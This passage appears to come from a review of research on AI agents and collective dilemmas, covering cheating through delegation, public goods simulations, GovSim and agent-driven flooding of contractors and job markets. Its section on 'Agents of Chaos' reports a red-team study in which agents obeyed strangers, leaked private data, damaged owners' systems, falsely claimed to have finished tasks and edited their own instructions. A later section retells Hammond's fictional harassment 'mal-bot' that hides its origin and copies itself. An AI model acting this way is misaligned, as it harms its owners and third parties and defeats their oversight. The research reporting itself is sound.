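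*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. The effect probably depends on how people delegate.

One difference is whether people give the machine a goal or a rule. In the dice experiment, participants used a dial to set a goal and left the method to the machine. In the group experiments, participants picked or wrote the strategy itself. Many everyday requests to an agent are goals. Ana can ask for the earliest appointment without telling her agent to flood the booking service, which she might hesitate to write as a rule. Still, participants who wrote instructions in plain language asked for cheating about as often as those who wrote rules, so using plain language does not by itself have the same effect as the dial. Owners can also tell agents outright to be selfish or to consider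 the group, as Willis and colleagues do in their simulations. Instructions may matter less in some markets, since negotiating instructions had only a small effect in Project Deal, Anthropic's trial of a marketplace for agents.

Delegating can also fix a decision in advance. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think their agents worked as commitment devices, because a player who felt let down in round four could not retaliate in round five. They cite work by Celso de Melo, who found that people were as fair when they wrote down a choice for every possible situation beforehand as when they programmed a machine. This suggests that deciding in advance affects fairness more than using a machine does.

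But people who delegated reporting their die rolls to a machine also fixed their instructions in advance, and they cheated more. Deciding in advance can stop someone from reacting badly to other people, but the dice task had no other players. If an owner wants to cheat from the start, committing early only makes the cheating more consistent.

Fixing a strategy early also changes when mistakes happen. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models this for the six-player game with 90% risk. People who play in person can make a mistake in any round, while people who delegate can make one only when they choose or program the agent, which then runs exactly as set. Groups succeeded more often with ready-made agents than in person as long as the chance of a mistake was below about 45%. For self-programmed agents,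 the limit was about 16%. The model suggests that most owners would do better with a short menu of well-understood agents than with many settings. The self-programmed agents in the 2025 experiment were imprecise, which fits this result, but that game had a lower risk and so does not test the model directly.

People may also feel less responsible when they delegate through a dial. They can deny having asked for a lie, which is harder to do if they wrote the strategy themselves. People use human agents in a similar way. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who hired someone to share out money on their behalf tended to choose the agents who gave least away. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Köbis and colleagues asked participants many questions about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

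The experiments also differ in who bears the loss. Cheating in the dice task cost the researchers a few cents, while a selfish agent in the group game put its owner's money at risk. Booking systems and crowded inboxes are more like the dice task, because most of the harm falls on strangers.

### Checking an agent's work

Owners could limit some of this harm by checking what their agents do. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that checking is itself a social dilemma. Everyone benefits when people verify AI output before relying on it or passing it on, but each person saves effort by leaving the checking to others.

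Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents sometimes book the wrong slot. Checking costs an owner 5 in time. It saves that owner 3 in cancellation fees and saves the other owner 4, because fewer slots go to waste. The payoffs, compared with nobody checking, are:

| | Ben checks | Ben does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana checks** | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana −2, Ben 4 |
| **Ana does not check** | Ana 4, Ben −2 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

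This is another prisoner's dilemma, so neither owner checks, and each misses the 2 they would have gained if both had. The dilemma arises because checking costs 5, which is more than it saves the checker (3) but less than it saves the two owners together (7). If cancellation fees rose so that checking saved the checker 6, self-interest would lead both to check. People probably do check their agents' flight bookings, because they would bear most of the cost of a mistake.

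Hila also describes how careless delegation could become locked in. In his model, the value of delegating to someone when *n* people do it is

*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort involved and *rn* is the benefit of working the same way as everyone else. He expects quality to fall once enough people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the skill to notice them. If quality drops from 10 to 7 and effort stays at 2, the first term falls from 5 to 3.5. A benefit of 2 from fitting in would more than make up for that, so people would carry on despite the worse results.

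If people skip checks mainly because everyone else does, a group that agrees to check can keep to its agreement without enforcement. In the version shown in the payoff table, however, each owner would still gain by breaking the agreement, so someone would have to enforce it. Hila expects communication to work in small groups and thinks larger ones will need institutional rules. His argument is theoretical, and he has no data on how often people check or how much their checks are worth to others.

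Checking an agent's work helps only if the person checking improves the result. If the "human filter" is real, the bargainers who made their Advisor's offers more cautious reduced the gains for everyone. Owners are more useful for catching a booking on the wrong day than for second-guessing a price that the agent understands better.

### Whose instructions agents follow

A commitment made through an agent also depends on the agent continuing to follow its owner's instructions. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this in *Agents of Chaos* with six agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and could use email, chat, stored files and system commands. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to make them fail.

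In the eleven case studies, some agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed private information and damaged their owners' systems. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished. Some of the researchers' attempts failed. The agents rarely acted on their own initiative and usually asked for detailed instructions.

Shapira and colleagues showed that such failures can happen but did not try to estimate how often they do. They also gave the agents unusually wide access and ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's communication channels. A commercial product may have better protection, but an agent that bargains for its owner has to read messages from strangers, so it can't avoid this risk altogether.

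Ana's stubborn agent gives her no bargaining advantage if Ben can talk it into accepting less. The OpenClaw agents could even edit the files that held their own operating instructions, so a rule that an owner set in advance might later change.

False reports also make checking more work, because Ana has to look at the booking itself and not just her agent's report. If that raises the cost of a check from 5 to 8, it exceeds the 7 that the check saves the two owners together, so they are better off leaving the mistakes uncorrected.

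## How mutual defection becomes stable

In the booking example, Ana always knows whose agent slowed the service down, because Ben is the only other user. A real service may have thousands of users. As the number grows, an agent that holds back does less for its own owner, and defectors become harder to identify and respond to.

### More players, smaller returns

Economists often study dilemmas with many players through the public goods game. Willis and colleagues use a version in which each of *n* players has 1 unit per round and either contributes it to a common pot or free-rides by keeping it. The pot doubles, and every player gets an equal share of it, including those who paid nothing. If *m* players contribute, each player's payoff is

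2*m*/*n* + (1 if the player free-rides).

Each player gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back only 2/*n* from that contribution.

| | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Return on a contribution to its giver | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Total benefit to the other players | 1.50 | 1.97 |
| Net loss to the giver | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Payoff of a lone free rider | 2.50 | 2.97 |
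| Payoff of a lone contributor | 0.50 | 0.03 |

In any group of three or more, 2/*n* is below 1, so free-riding is the dominant choice in a single round and universal free-riding is the only equilibrium. This is the simplest way for mutual defection to arise, and it requires no mistakes or distrust.

Small coalitions can do little to overcome mutual defection. Contributors do better than they would under universal free-riding only if more than half the group contributes, which takes 3 players out of 4 or 33 out of 64. Two friends who contribute in a group of four get 1 each, the same as if nobody contributed, but in a group of 64 they would get 0.06 each.

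*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem among agents from different organisations that share a resource. Agents that limit their use of it soon lose out to agents that do not, so the paper argues that a shared governance framework has to enforce the limits.

### When repetition sustains restraint

Agents that use the same service every day can base today's choice on what happened yesterday. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents both hold back until one of them grabs, and from then on both always grab. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Suppose also that another round follows each one with probability δ, the continuation probability.

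If Ana's agent grabs today, she gets 4 instead of 3. In every later round she gets 2 instead of 3. So she gains 1 now and loses 1 in each further round. The expected number of further rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Grabbing therefore does not pay if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

In other words, restraint can last if Ana can expect at least one more round with Ben.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this result in *CoopEval*. If every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the one-off game, repetition can sustain that outcome when the continuation probability is high enough. They also point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under repetition. If Ben's agent will grab in every round whatever happens, Ana's agent does best by grabbing too.

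The same calculation works for the public goods game. A free rider gains 1 − 2/*n* once and then, if everyone else stops contributing, loses 1 in every later round. The minimum continuation probability is 0.33 in a group of four and 0.49 in a group of 64, and it stays below one half however large the group is. Group size therefore hardly matters in this calculation, but the calculation assumes that everyone notices a single free rider and reacts to it, that nobody free-rides by accident, that the group stays together and that nobody knows which round is the last.

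### Why repetition works less well in large groups

Changing partners weakens the threat of retaliation, because Ana's agent meets the same partner less often. If it has 100 bookings left and competes each time with one of 1,000 other agents picked at random, it can expect to meet any particular agent 0.1 more times, far below the one meeting that restraint requires.

Tewolde and colleagues tested this with six language models, which they told to maximise their own points in four different dilemmas. They scored the results from 0 (everyone defected) to 1 (everyone cooperated). The average was 0.07 in one-off games and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. When partners changed every round but each agent could see its new partner's record, the average was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when agents could also see the records of their partner's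 earlier partners, even though this should have helped them tell a justified defection from an unprovoked one.

A known last round also encourages defection. If a game has exactly 20 rounds, a self-interested agent free-rides in round 20 because there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded. Nothing it does in round 19 can then affect round 20, so it free-rides there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Language models rarely follow this reasoning back to the first round, but many stop cooperating at the end. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, strategies written to be selfish almost always defected in the final round.

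An agent can habitually stop contributing even when doing so hurts the agent itself. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had language models play the six-player game with a shared target that Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 and Fernández Domingos and colleagues later used to study delegation. Each player has 40 units, and a fair share is 20, paid over ten rounds. One model, Qwen3-235B, usually paid its fair share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. In mixed groups that were one round of fair shares short of the target, it paid nothing in the last round 92% of the time. If its payment would have completed the target, and players had a 90% risk of losing everything if the group missed the target, then by not paying it gave up a certain 20 units for a 10% chance of 22.

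One such agent can make a group fail. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Few booking services have an announced last round, but an owner who is about to move away or close an account is in much the same position as a player who knows the last round is coming.

Anonymity makes it hard to retaliate against the right agent. In the games designed by Willis and colleagues, an agent learns how many others contributed in the previous round but not which ones. It can respond to a defector only by withholding its own contribution, which in a group of 64 takes 0.03 from the defector's payoff and the same from each of the 62 others. For grim trigger to work, 63 agents would have to abandon almost complete cooperation because of one defector. If they tolerate one defector instead,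 each agent has an incentive to be that defector.

An agent also learns less from a total for 63 opponents than from the moves of a single opponent. In an earlier two-player study by the same group, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), many of the strategies that models wrote contained code to detect simple patterns in play. Such patterns are harder to detect in a total, which reveals little about what any one opponent is doing.

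Accidental defections can also end cooperation, especially in large groups. Suppose each agent accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds. A group of four has a 45% chance of getting through 20 rounds without a mistake, but a group of 64 has only a 53% chance of getting through one round. If every agent played grim trigger, the larger group would probably stop cooperating within a few rounds. Even mild retaliation can lower payoffs. If Ana's and Ben's agents each copy the other's last move, they take turns grabbing after one accidental grab, and each owner averages 2.5 instead of 3 until another mistake breaks the pattern.

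How much damage a mistake does depends on whether agents try cooperating again. Willis and colleagues print the most typical strategy that each model wrote for the public goods game. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategy contributes in the first round, then only if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. If fewer than half of a group of copies contributed in any round, none of them would contribute again. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's cooperative strategy also stops when too few others contribute, but in most later rounds it has a 50% chance of trying again. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategy gives up permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others contributed.

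### Copying whoever earns more

Defection can also spread among owners who never think about game theory. Ana might hear that a friend's agent gets better tables and copy the friend's settings. In a round of the public goods game, a free rider always earns 1 more than a contributor in the same group. Anyone who copies the most successful person in their own group will therefore copy a free rider, even while everyone's payoffs are falling.

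Comparing people across groups weakens this effect, because a contributor in a generous group can earn more than a free rider in a selfish one. If agents always contribute or always free-ride, and groups form at random from a large population, free riders still earn 1 − 2/*n* more on average, which is 0.5 in groups of four and 0.97 in groups of 64. Agents that respond to each other may be able to make up the gap of 0.5, because one agent's contribution in a group of four is a third of what each opponent can observe, and so may well decide whether the others keep contributing. In a group of 64, hardly anyone would notice a single agent's contribution.

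### A simulation with 512 users

To test how far this process goes, Willis and colleagues had three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, write strategies for three games of 20 rounds each. They requested a collective attitude in half the prompts, using words such as "altruistic", and a selfish one in the other half, using words such as "opportunistic". The model described each strategy in plain language before turning it into code. This produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

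The first game is the public goods game. In the second, a collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units in any round when at least half the group gives up 1 unit. The third has a common pool that regrows after each round. If all players take a modest share, each gets 2 units per round and the pool stays full, but if they all take double in the first round, each gets 4 and the pool is permanently empty.

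The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. In each generation the users' agents played at least four games in random groups. Each user then compared their payoff with that of one other user and copied that person's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(own payoff − other's payoff)),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. This is quite a weak form of imitation. Users copy half the time when the payoffs are equal and only 73% of the time when the gap is as large as possible. A few users also changed model or attitude at random. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the last 100.

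| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| **Common pool** | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare is measured on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%). In the public goods game, 65% means that players averaged 1.65 per round, and 4% means 1.04, barely more than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed. The 23% for the collective-risk game is a poor result. The worst case in that game is a group that falls one contributor short and wastes its contributions, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes would score 24%. In the common pool, players in large groups collected about 10 units each over the whole game, out of a possible 42.

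Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini did best in large groups, ending with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Users were more divided in the common pool game, where selfish Claude had 38% and selfish GPT had 29%.

A selfish attitude sometimes led to a good result. When Willis and colleagues made imitation four times as sensitive to payoffs, selfish Gemini came to make up 87% of the population in the common-pool game with groups of four, and welfare rose to 94%. Restraint can be in an agent's own interest in such small groups because taking too much soon leaves less for the agent itself. If one agent in a group of four takes double from a full pool, the next round starts with 16% less, compared with under 1% less in a group of 64.

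A collective attitude did not always produce a good result either. Before adding imitation, the researchers tested fixed mixtures of each model's collective and selfish strategies. In the common pool, groups of 64 Gemini strategies, all collective, achieved only 50% of the possible welfare. In the public goods game, welfare among Claude's and GPT's strategies dropped sharply once the collective share fell to around 40%. This is consistent with their typical collective strategies, which are much less willing to contribute when most others don't. The same instruction also produced different behavior across models. Across all the histories tested, Claude's collective strategies contributed 68% of the time and Gemini's contributed 39%.

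Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because of group selection, in which some groups happen to contain only collective agents and do so well that others copy them. But when they raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which evens out luck in how agents are grouped, welfare in the small groups hardly changed (63%, 57% and 90%). Reciprocity within groups may therefore explain more of the difference than group selection does.

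### How far the simulation carries over

The public goods result depends most on the assumption that the multiplier is fixed. Contributions double in value whatever the group's size, so increasing the group from 4 players to 64 also cuts a contributor's return on each unit given from 0.5 to 0.03. Keeping that return at 0.5 would require a multiplier of 32. The simulation therefore doesn't show that large groups fail when each person's incentive to contribute stays the same.

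For many shared services, though, the assumption is realistic. The capacity that Ana's agent frees by sending fewer requests does not grow with the number of users. Similarly, in the collective-risk game, one player's contribution is less likely to decide the outcome in a larger group. If each of the other players contributes with a probability of one half, that contribution is decisive 38% of the time in a group of four and 10% of the time in a group of 64.

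The design also rules out most of the ways people deal with such problems. Agents can't talk, recognise each other or sign agreements, and the models were told in their prompts that they shared no norms with their opponents. The results describe what happens when nobody has set up any such means of cooperating. Some booking services may have similar conditions, but a provider could change them.

Users in the simulation care only about payoffs and can switch models freely. Real owners may stay with a familiar product, and many will never learn how well anyone else's agent does, so imitation should be slower and less accurate. Slower imitation may not change where the population ends up. With copying only a quarter as sensitive to payoffs, welfare in groups of 64 was still only 19% to 26%. At four times the original sensitivity, it was 1% in the public goods game, 24% in the collective-risk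 game and 8% in the common pool. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risks, not as precise predictions.

Finally, the three models are small, and the researchers ran them at low reasoning effort to save money. Larger models that reason for longer might write strategies that recover better from mistakes, or they might be better at exploiting others.

### Do better models defect more?

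In 2024, better models seemed to cooperate more. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month. They can also talk between catches. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, sustaining the resource for a full year in 53% of runs, while most of the models never did.

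The weakest models emptied the lake in the first month and got about 20 tons each, when restraint would have given each of them 120 tons over the year. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of overfishing. Better reasoning could correct that, but not the conflict of interest in the booking table.

GovSim also found that communication reduced overuse by 21%, but that cooperation was fragile. When a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total catch nearly halved.

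Later studies changed the rules of such simulations. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds leaders, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) lets one agent take everything left in the pool. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses no communication and changes how the agents reason. Each agent works out a division of labour from the situation they can all see and then does the part that fits its role, instead of predicting what the others will do. Total gain in GovSim rose from 207 to 400. But the researchers gave every agent the same method. Separate owners would each have to choose it, and any of them might do better with an agent that took more than its share.

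By 2025, stronger reasoning had begun to look like an obstacle to cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, the agents could also join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed a quarter or less of its tokens in 69% of cases, and o1-preview did so in 51%. Four conventional models, including GPT-4o, never did.

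The pattern was less clear for o3-mini, another reasoning model. It free-rode in 7% of cases on its low reasoning setting, 0% on medium and 30% on high. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run. The study therefore shows that some reasoning models free-rode a lot, but not that free-riding rises steadily with reasoning.

Newer results suggest that instructions matter at least as much as extended reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected almost every time in one-off dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But Tewolde's team told every model to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal.

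Huynh and colleagues varied the goal stated in the prompt. With no stated goal, four of their five models paid about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid at zero risk, when paying could only lose them money. When the prompt said that only the player's own final cash mattered, contributions at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 20 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed for Grok 4.20.

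These models seem to share more by default than by calculation. Three of them mostly gave the right answer when asked whether contributing or keeping the money paid better at a given risk, yet they kept contributing the same amount. Such a default could protect a shared service for a while, but it would be weakest in agents whose owners tell them to put their own interests first. The evidence comes from one game with only ten runs per condition, and the standard prompt told the agents that the group "must" reach its target.

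The benefit of extra ability may also depend on how scarce the resource is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that more sophisticated populations overloaded a shared resource more often than less sophisticated ones when it was scarce and less often when it was plentiful, though the models were tiny by current standards.

### When imitation favours restraint

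Imitation can spread either defection or cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that scored above average became more common. In one-off games, this selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02. In repeated games with fixed partners, it raised the average from 0.59 to 0.99, because models that couldn't sustain cooperation scored lower and disappeared. The groups had only two or three players, each player knew who had done what, and nobody knew when the game would end. The groups of 64 in the simulation by Willis and colleagues met none of these conditions.

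Huynh and colleagues seem at first to contradict Willis and colleagues about the effect of size. When the whole population was one group of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to the rest of its group. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its fair share, when the risk was 50% or 90%, but still favoured Qwen when the risk was 10%.

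Willis and colleagues increased the number of agents sharing one resource, while Huynh and colleagues kept that number at six and increased the number of people whose results an owner could compare. In a single group, whoever contributes least always earns most, even if the group fails. When there are other groups, the owner of an agent that dropped out can see people doing better in groups that met their target. Restraint therefore seems most likely to spread when few agents share each resource and owners compare results widely. A national booking service may let owners compare results widely, but with many agents sharing each resource.

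Imitation can also sustain a good outcome more easily in the collective-risk game than in the booking game. When the risk is high, the collective-risk game has a good equilibrium, and imitation only has to keep the population there. In the booking game, it would have to lead agents away from their dominant choice.

Punishment can destabilize mutual defection. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), language-model agents share restaurant bills and can punish those who order expensive meals. Through imitation, the whole population came to order cheaply and punish those who didn't. The researchers had assigned the strategies at the start, so the result shows that punishers can take over once they exist, but not that owners would choose agents that spend money on punishing strangers.

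### Answering a harmful bot with another

Samuel Hammond imagines a more hostile route to mutual defection in his blog post *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (Second Best, 2023). A rejected man gives a "mal-bot" his former girlfriend's photos, fears and food allergies, and tells it to terrorise her, avoid detection and copy itself. The bot uses synthetic voices to threaten to kill her dog, keeps sending her food that contains her allergens, and applies for credit cards in her name. When she moves, it works out her new location from a selfie. The man eventually regrets what he did but can't stop the bot, which now runs on thousands of computers. She wants revenge and downloads a mal-bot of her own, and Hammond leaves readers to work out the resulting equilibrium.

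He doesn't solve it himself, but a simple model helps. Suppose the sender of a mal-bot loses 2 points through effort and legal risk. Someone who has not been attacked gains nothing by sending one, so they leave others alone. After an attack, revenge is worth 3 points, so they send one back. Two people then have two equilibria, one in which neither attacks and one in which both do. A single attack, perhaps by someone unusually vindictive, is enough to move them from the first to the second. The scenario is a coherent account of how a feud between two people starts and persists.

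Hammond makes the larger claim that a small minority of such users could create an "agentic tragedy of the commons". Retaliation spreads through a population only if each attack provokes more than one further attack on average. If each attack has one victim and one victim in five retaliates, 100 initial attacks lead to about 125 in total. If each attack has ten victims and one in five still retaliates, every attack leads to two more, and the number of attacks doubles with each wave.

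The scenario as told is closer to the first case. The woman is the only intended victim, and she strikes back at the man who began it, so the chain ends with them. It would spread if the copies harmed bystanders or if victims blamed the wrong people. Misplaced blame seems quite likely, since the bot is built to hide its origin.

Her revenge also does nothing to protect her, because the man already wants the attack to stop and can't stop it. Screening her calls and freezing her credit would help more. A threat of retaliation might have deterred him beforehand, but only if he had expected her to identify him. Forgiveness helps cooperation recover in repeated games, but here the attacks would continue even if the two made peace, because neither can recall their bots.

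Hammond's weaker premise, that some people will release harmful agents simply because they can, is easier to accept. He points out that someone built an agent called ChaosGPT soon after GPT models became widely available. A few such people could do a great deal of damage without anyone retaliating. That would be a serious crime problem, but it would differ from a commons, where almost every user gains by taking more, because most people would still prefer not to attack anyone.

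Retaliatory adoption is more plausible with ordinary agents than with mal-bots, because it is legal and doesn't require a desire for revenge. If Ben's agent starts grabbing appointments, Ana raises her payoff from 1 to 2 by letting hers grab them too.

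## Overuse of shared attention and capacity

A person often has to handle an agent's request. A plumber can answer only so many enquiries in an evening, and a recruiter can read only so many applications. With agents, asking takes almost no effort, but the plumber and the recruiter have no more time than before. An extra request is therefore a small version of grabbing in the booking example, because it helps the agent's owner and makes everyone else slightly less likely to get a reply.

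### A hundred customers and twenty plumbers

Suppose 100 customers want quotes from 20 plumbers, and each plumber has time to answer 5 requests. The plumbers can send 100 replies in total, an average of one per customer. Assume that customers spread their requests evenly and that plumbers choose at random which requests to answer.

If every customer sends 2 requests, the plumbers receive 200 and answer half of them, so each customer expects 1 reply. If only Ana gets an agent that contacts all 20 plumbers, they receive 218 requests and answer 46% of them, so Ana expects about 9 replies. Once everyone has such an agent, the plumbers receive 2,000 requests and answer 5% of them, so each customer again expects 1 reply but sends ten times as many requests to get it.

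| | Expected replies | Chance of at least one reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone sends 2** | 1 | 75% |
| **Ana sends 20, the others send 2** | Ana 9.2, others 0.92 | Ana over 99%, others 71% |
| **Everyone sends 20** | 1 | 64% |

Most people need only one plumber, so the last column matters more. It falls from 75% to 64% because some customers now get three or four replies while more get none. If each customer sent a single request to a plumber with a free slot, all 100 would get a reply.

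When everyone sends 20 requests, the twentieth raises a customer's chance of a reply by about 1.9 percentage points. If a reply is worth $10, that request is worth about 19 cents. Few people would write to a twentieth plumber for so small a gain, but an agent will if sending the request costs one cent.

### A simulated market for contractors

An agent that asks widely may find someone who suits its owner better, an advantage the plumber example leaves out. Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas included this advantage in a simulation described in their 2026 Strange Loop Canon blog post, *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*. Each simulated customer looking for a contractor has six weights for how much different qualities matter, and a match forms only if it is good enough for both sides. The jobs include some that are easy to describe on a form, such as mounting a television, and some that are not,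 such as repairing a historic staircase.

In a small market, customers got better matches when a language model worked out their preferences from a written description than when they filled in a standard form. Most of the benefit came from the model's reading of the text, and follow-up questions added little.

Krishnan and Imas then gave more and more customers an agent that sent its own messages to contractors. At full adoption, requests had risen fivefold, the response rate had fallen from 48% to 2%, and net welfare had dropped by 88%.

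These figures imply that contractors were sending only about a fifth as many replies as before. If the number of replies had stayed the same, five times as many requests would have cut the response rate to about 10%, not 2%.

This could happen if reading requests uses up the time for answering them. Suppose a contractor has an hour and needs 1 minute to read a request and 10 minutes to answer one. With 10 requests, reading takes 10 minutes and leaves time for 5 answers. With 50 requests, reading takes 50 minutes and leaves time for 1 answer. The response rate falls from 50% to 2%, close to the simulated result.

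But a contractor who stopped reading after 10 requests could still answer 5, and one with an agent to sort the inbox might do better. The size of the loss therefore depends on how contractors deal with a full inbox. The simulation also assumes that every customer's agent contacts contractors separately. The 88% is a possible result under these assumptions, not an estimate for any real market.

### What a price does, and whom it shuts out

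Krishnan and Imas next added money and an exchange, as they had in an earlier experiment on barter, so that agents could show how strongly they wanted a match. This recovered most of the lost welfare, partly because prices reduce the need for inquiries. If 100 customers each message 20 contractors, they send 2,000 messages. If each contractor instead posts a price and each customer contacts only the best option, 120 messages are enough, counting the posted prices.

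A fee for each request works more directly. In the plumber example, suppose that a reply is worth $10 and that customers pick plumbers at random. If each customer sends one request, about 83 get a reply, because some plumbers receive more than 5 requests and others fewer. A $3 fee is enough to keep everyone to one request, because even if everyone else sends two, a second request raises a customer's chance of a reply by only 25 percentage points, which is worth $2.50.

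With the fee, each customer has an 83% chance of a $10 reply and pays $3, for an average gain of $5.30. When requests were free and everyone sent 20, the average gain was $6.40. The fee raises the total gain to $8.30 per customer, but $3 of that goes to whoever collects the fee. Customers are better off only if enough of that $3 comes back to them, perhaps through lower bills.

The fee also drives away anyone who would pay less than about $3.60 for a reply. The market works better without requests from people who don't much need a plumber, but the fee also excludes people with a burst pipe and very little money, because what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their need. Krishnan and Imas varied how customers described their preferences and how the market matched them, but not how much money they had, so their simulation can't show who would lose access.

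A free quota of requests per person would treat rich and poor alike, but owners could evade it by running several agents.

### Job applications

Hiring provides some of the best evidence from real markets. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, comparing the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

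| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications per job** | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| **Applications per worker** | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| **Success rate per application (before = 1)** | 1 | 0.45 |
| **Hiring rate per job (before = 1)** | 1 | 0.97 |

As with the plumbers, applications per job doubled, the chance of success halved, and about the same share of jobs were filled. But the comparison doesn't show that AI was the cause. The number of applicants rose from about 92,000 to 134,000, while the number of jobs fell from about 33,000 to 27,500. These two changes explain most of the increase in applications per job, and the typical worker did not apply much more often. AI may have drawn in some of the new applicants, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

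The flood of AI-written cover letters also changed how employers chose workers. In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that writes a tailored cover letter in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. The correlation between a worker's reputation score and replies rose by 22%, which may favour established workers over newcomers. The study found no evidence that overall hiring or wages changed.

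Galdin and Silbert use a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT to estimate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but the total gain to workers and employers would fall by only 1%, far below the 88% in the contractor simulation. The estimate covers only the loss of information, not the time employers spend reading more applications.

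Freelancer.com already charges people who apply often. According to Cui and colleagues, free members could send 6 applications a month, while paying members could send 50 for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95. Only the $8.95 plan and above included the AI tool. At 9 or 10 cents per application, the fee is too low to discourage someone whose agent writes the letter. A fee high enough to halve the number of applications would most hurt people who have never won a job on the site and need many attempts to get one.

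More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell recruiting software, and these companies benefit if the problem looks serious. Axios (2026) reported figures from one recruiting firm, Ashby, showing that recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. The head of Greenhouse, another such firm, told Fortune (2026) that its job adverts attract about 254 applicants each and that a tool that applies to jobs automatically costs about $20.

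These tools are personal agents, but they probably account for only a small part of the rise. Workable's chief executive says they submit roughly 10% of applications on its platform, according to Recruiting Headlines' *How Recruiting Is Evolving in the Age of Mass-Apply Bots*. If the same share held at Ashby's customers, removing them would cut applications per hire from 291 to about 262. The rest of the increase would then come from people who apply themselves, perhaps with a chatbot's help or because jobs are harder to find. If most applicants had agents, applications per hire could rise much further.

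### When diversity among agents helps

Agents that send only one request each can still overload a plumber if they all choose the same one. If 100 agents spread their requests evenly, all 100 customers get a reply, compared with about 83 if the agents choose at random and only 5 if they all choose the plumber with the highest rating. Diversity therefore helps when agents have to spread out over several options, but not when every agent contacts all of them.

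Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the effect of similar choices. Suppose *N* agents each use a service with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ. The variance of total demand is then

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

If 100 agents each use a service half the time, average demand is 50. When they choose independently, the standard deviation is 5, and demand exceeds a capacity of 60 about 2% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' choices leaves average demand unchanged but raises the standard deviation to 16.5, so demand exceeds 60 roughly a quarter of the time.

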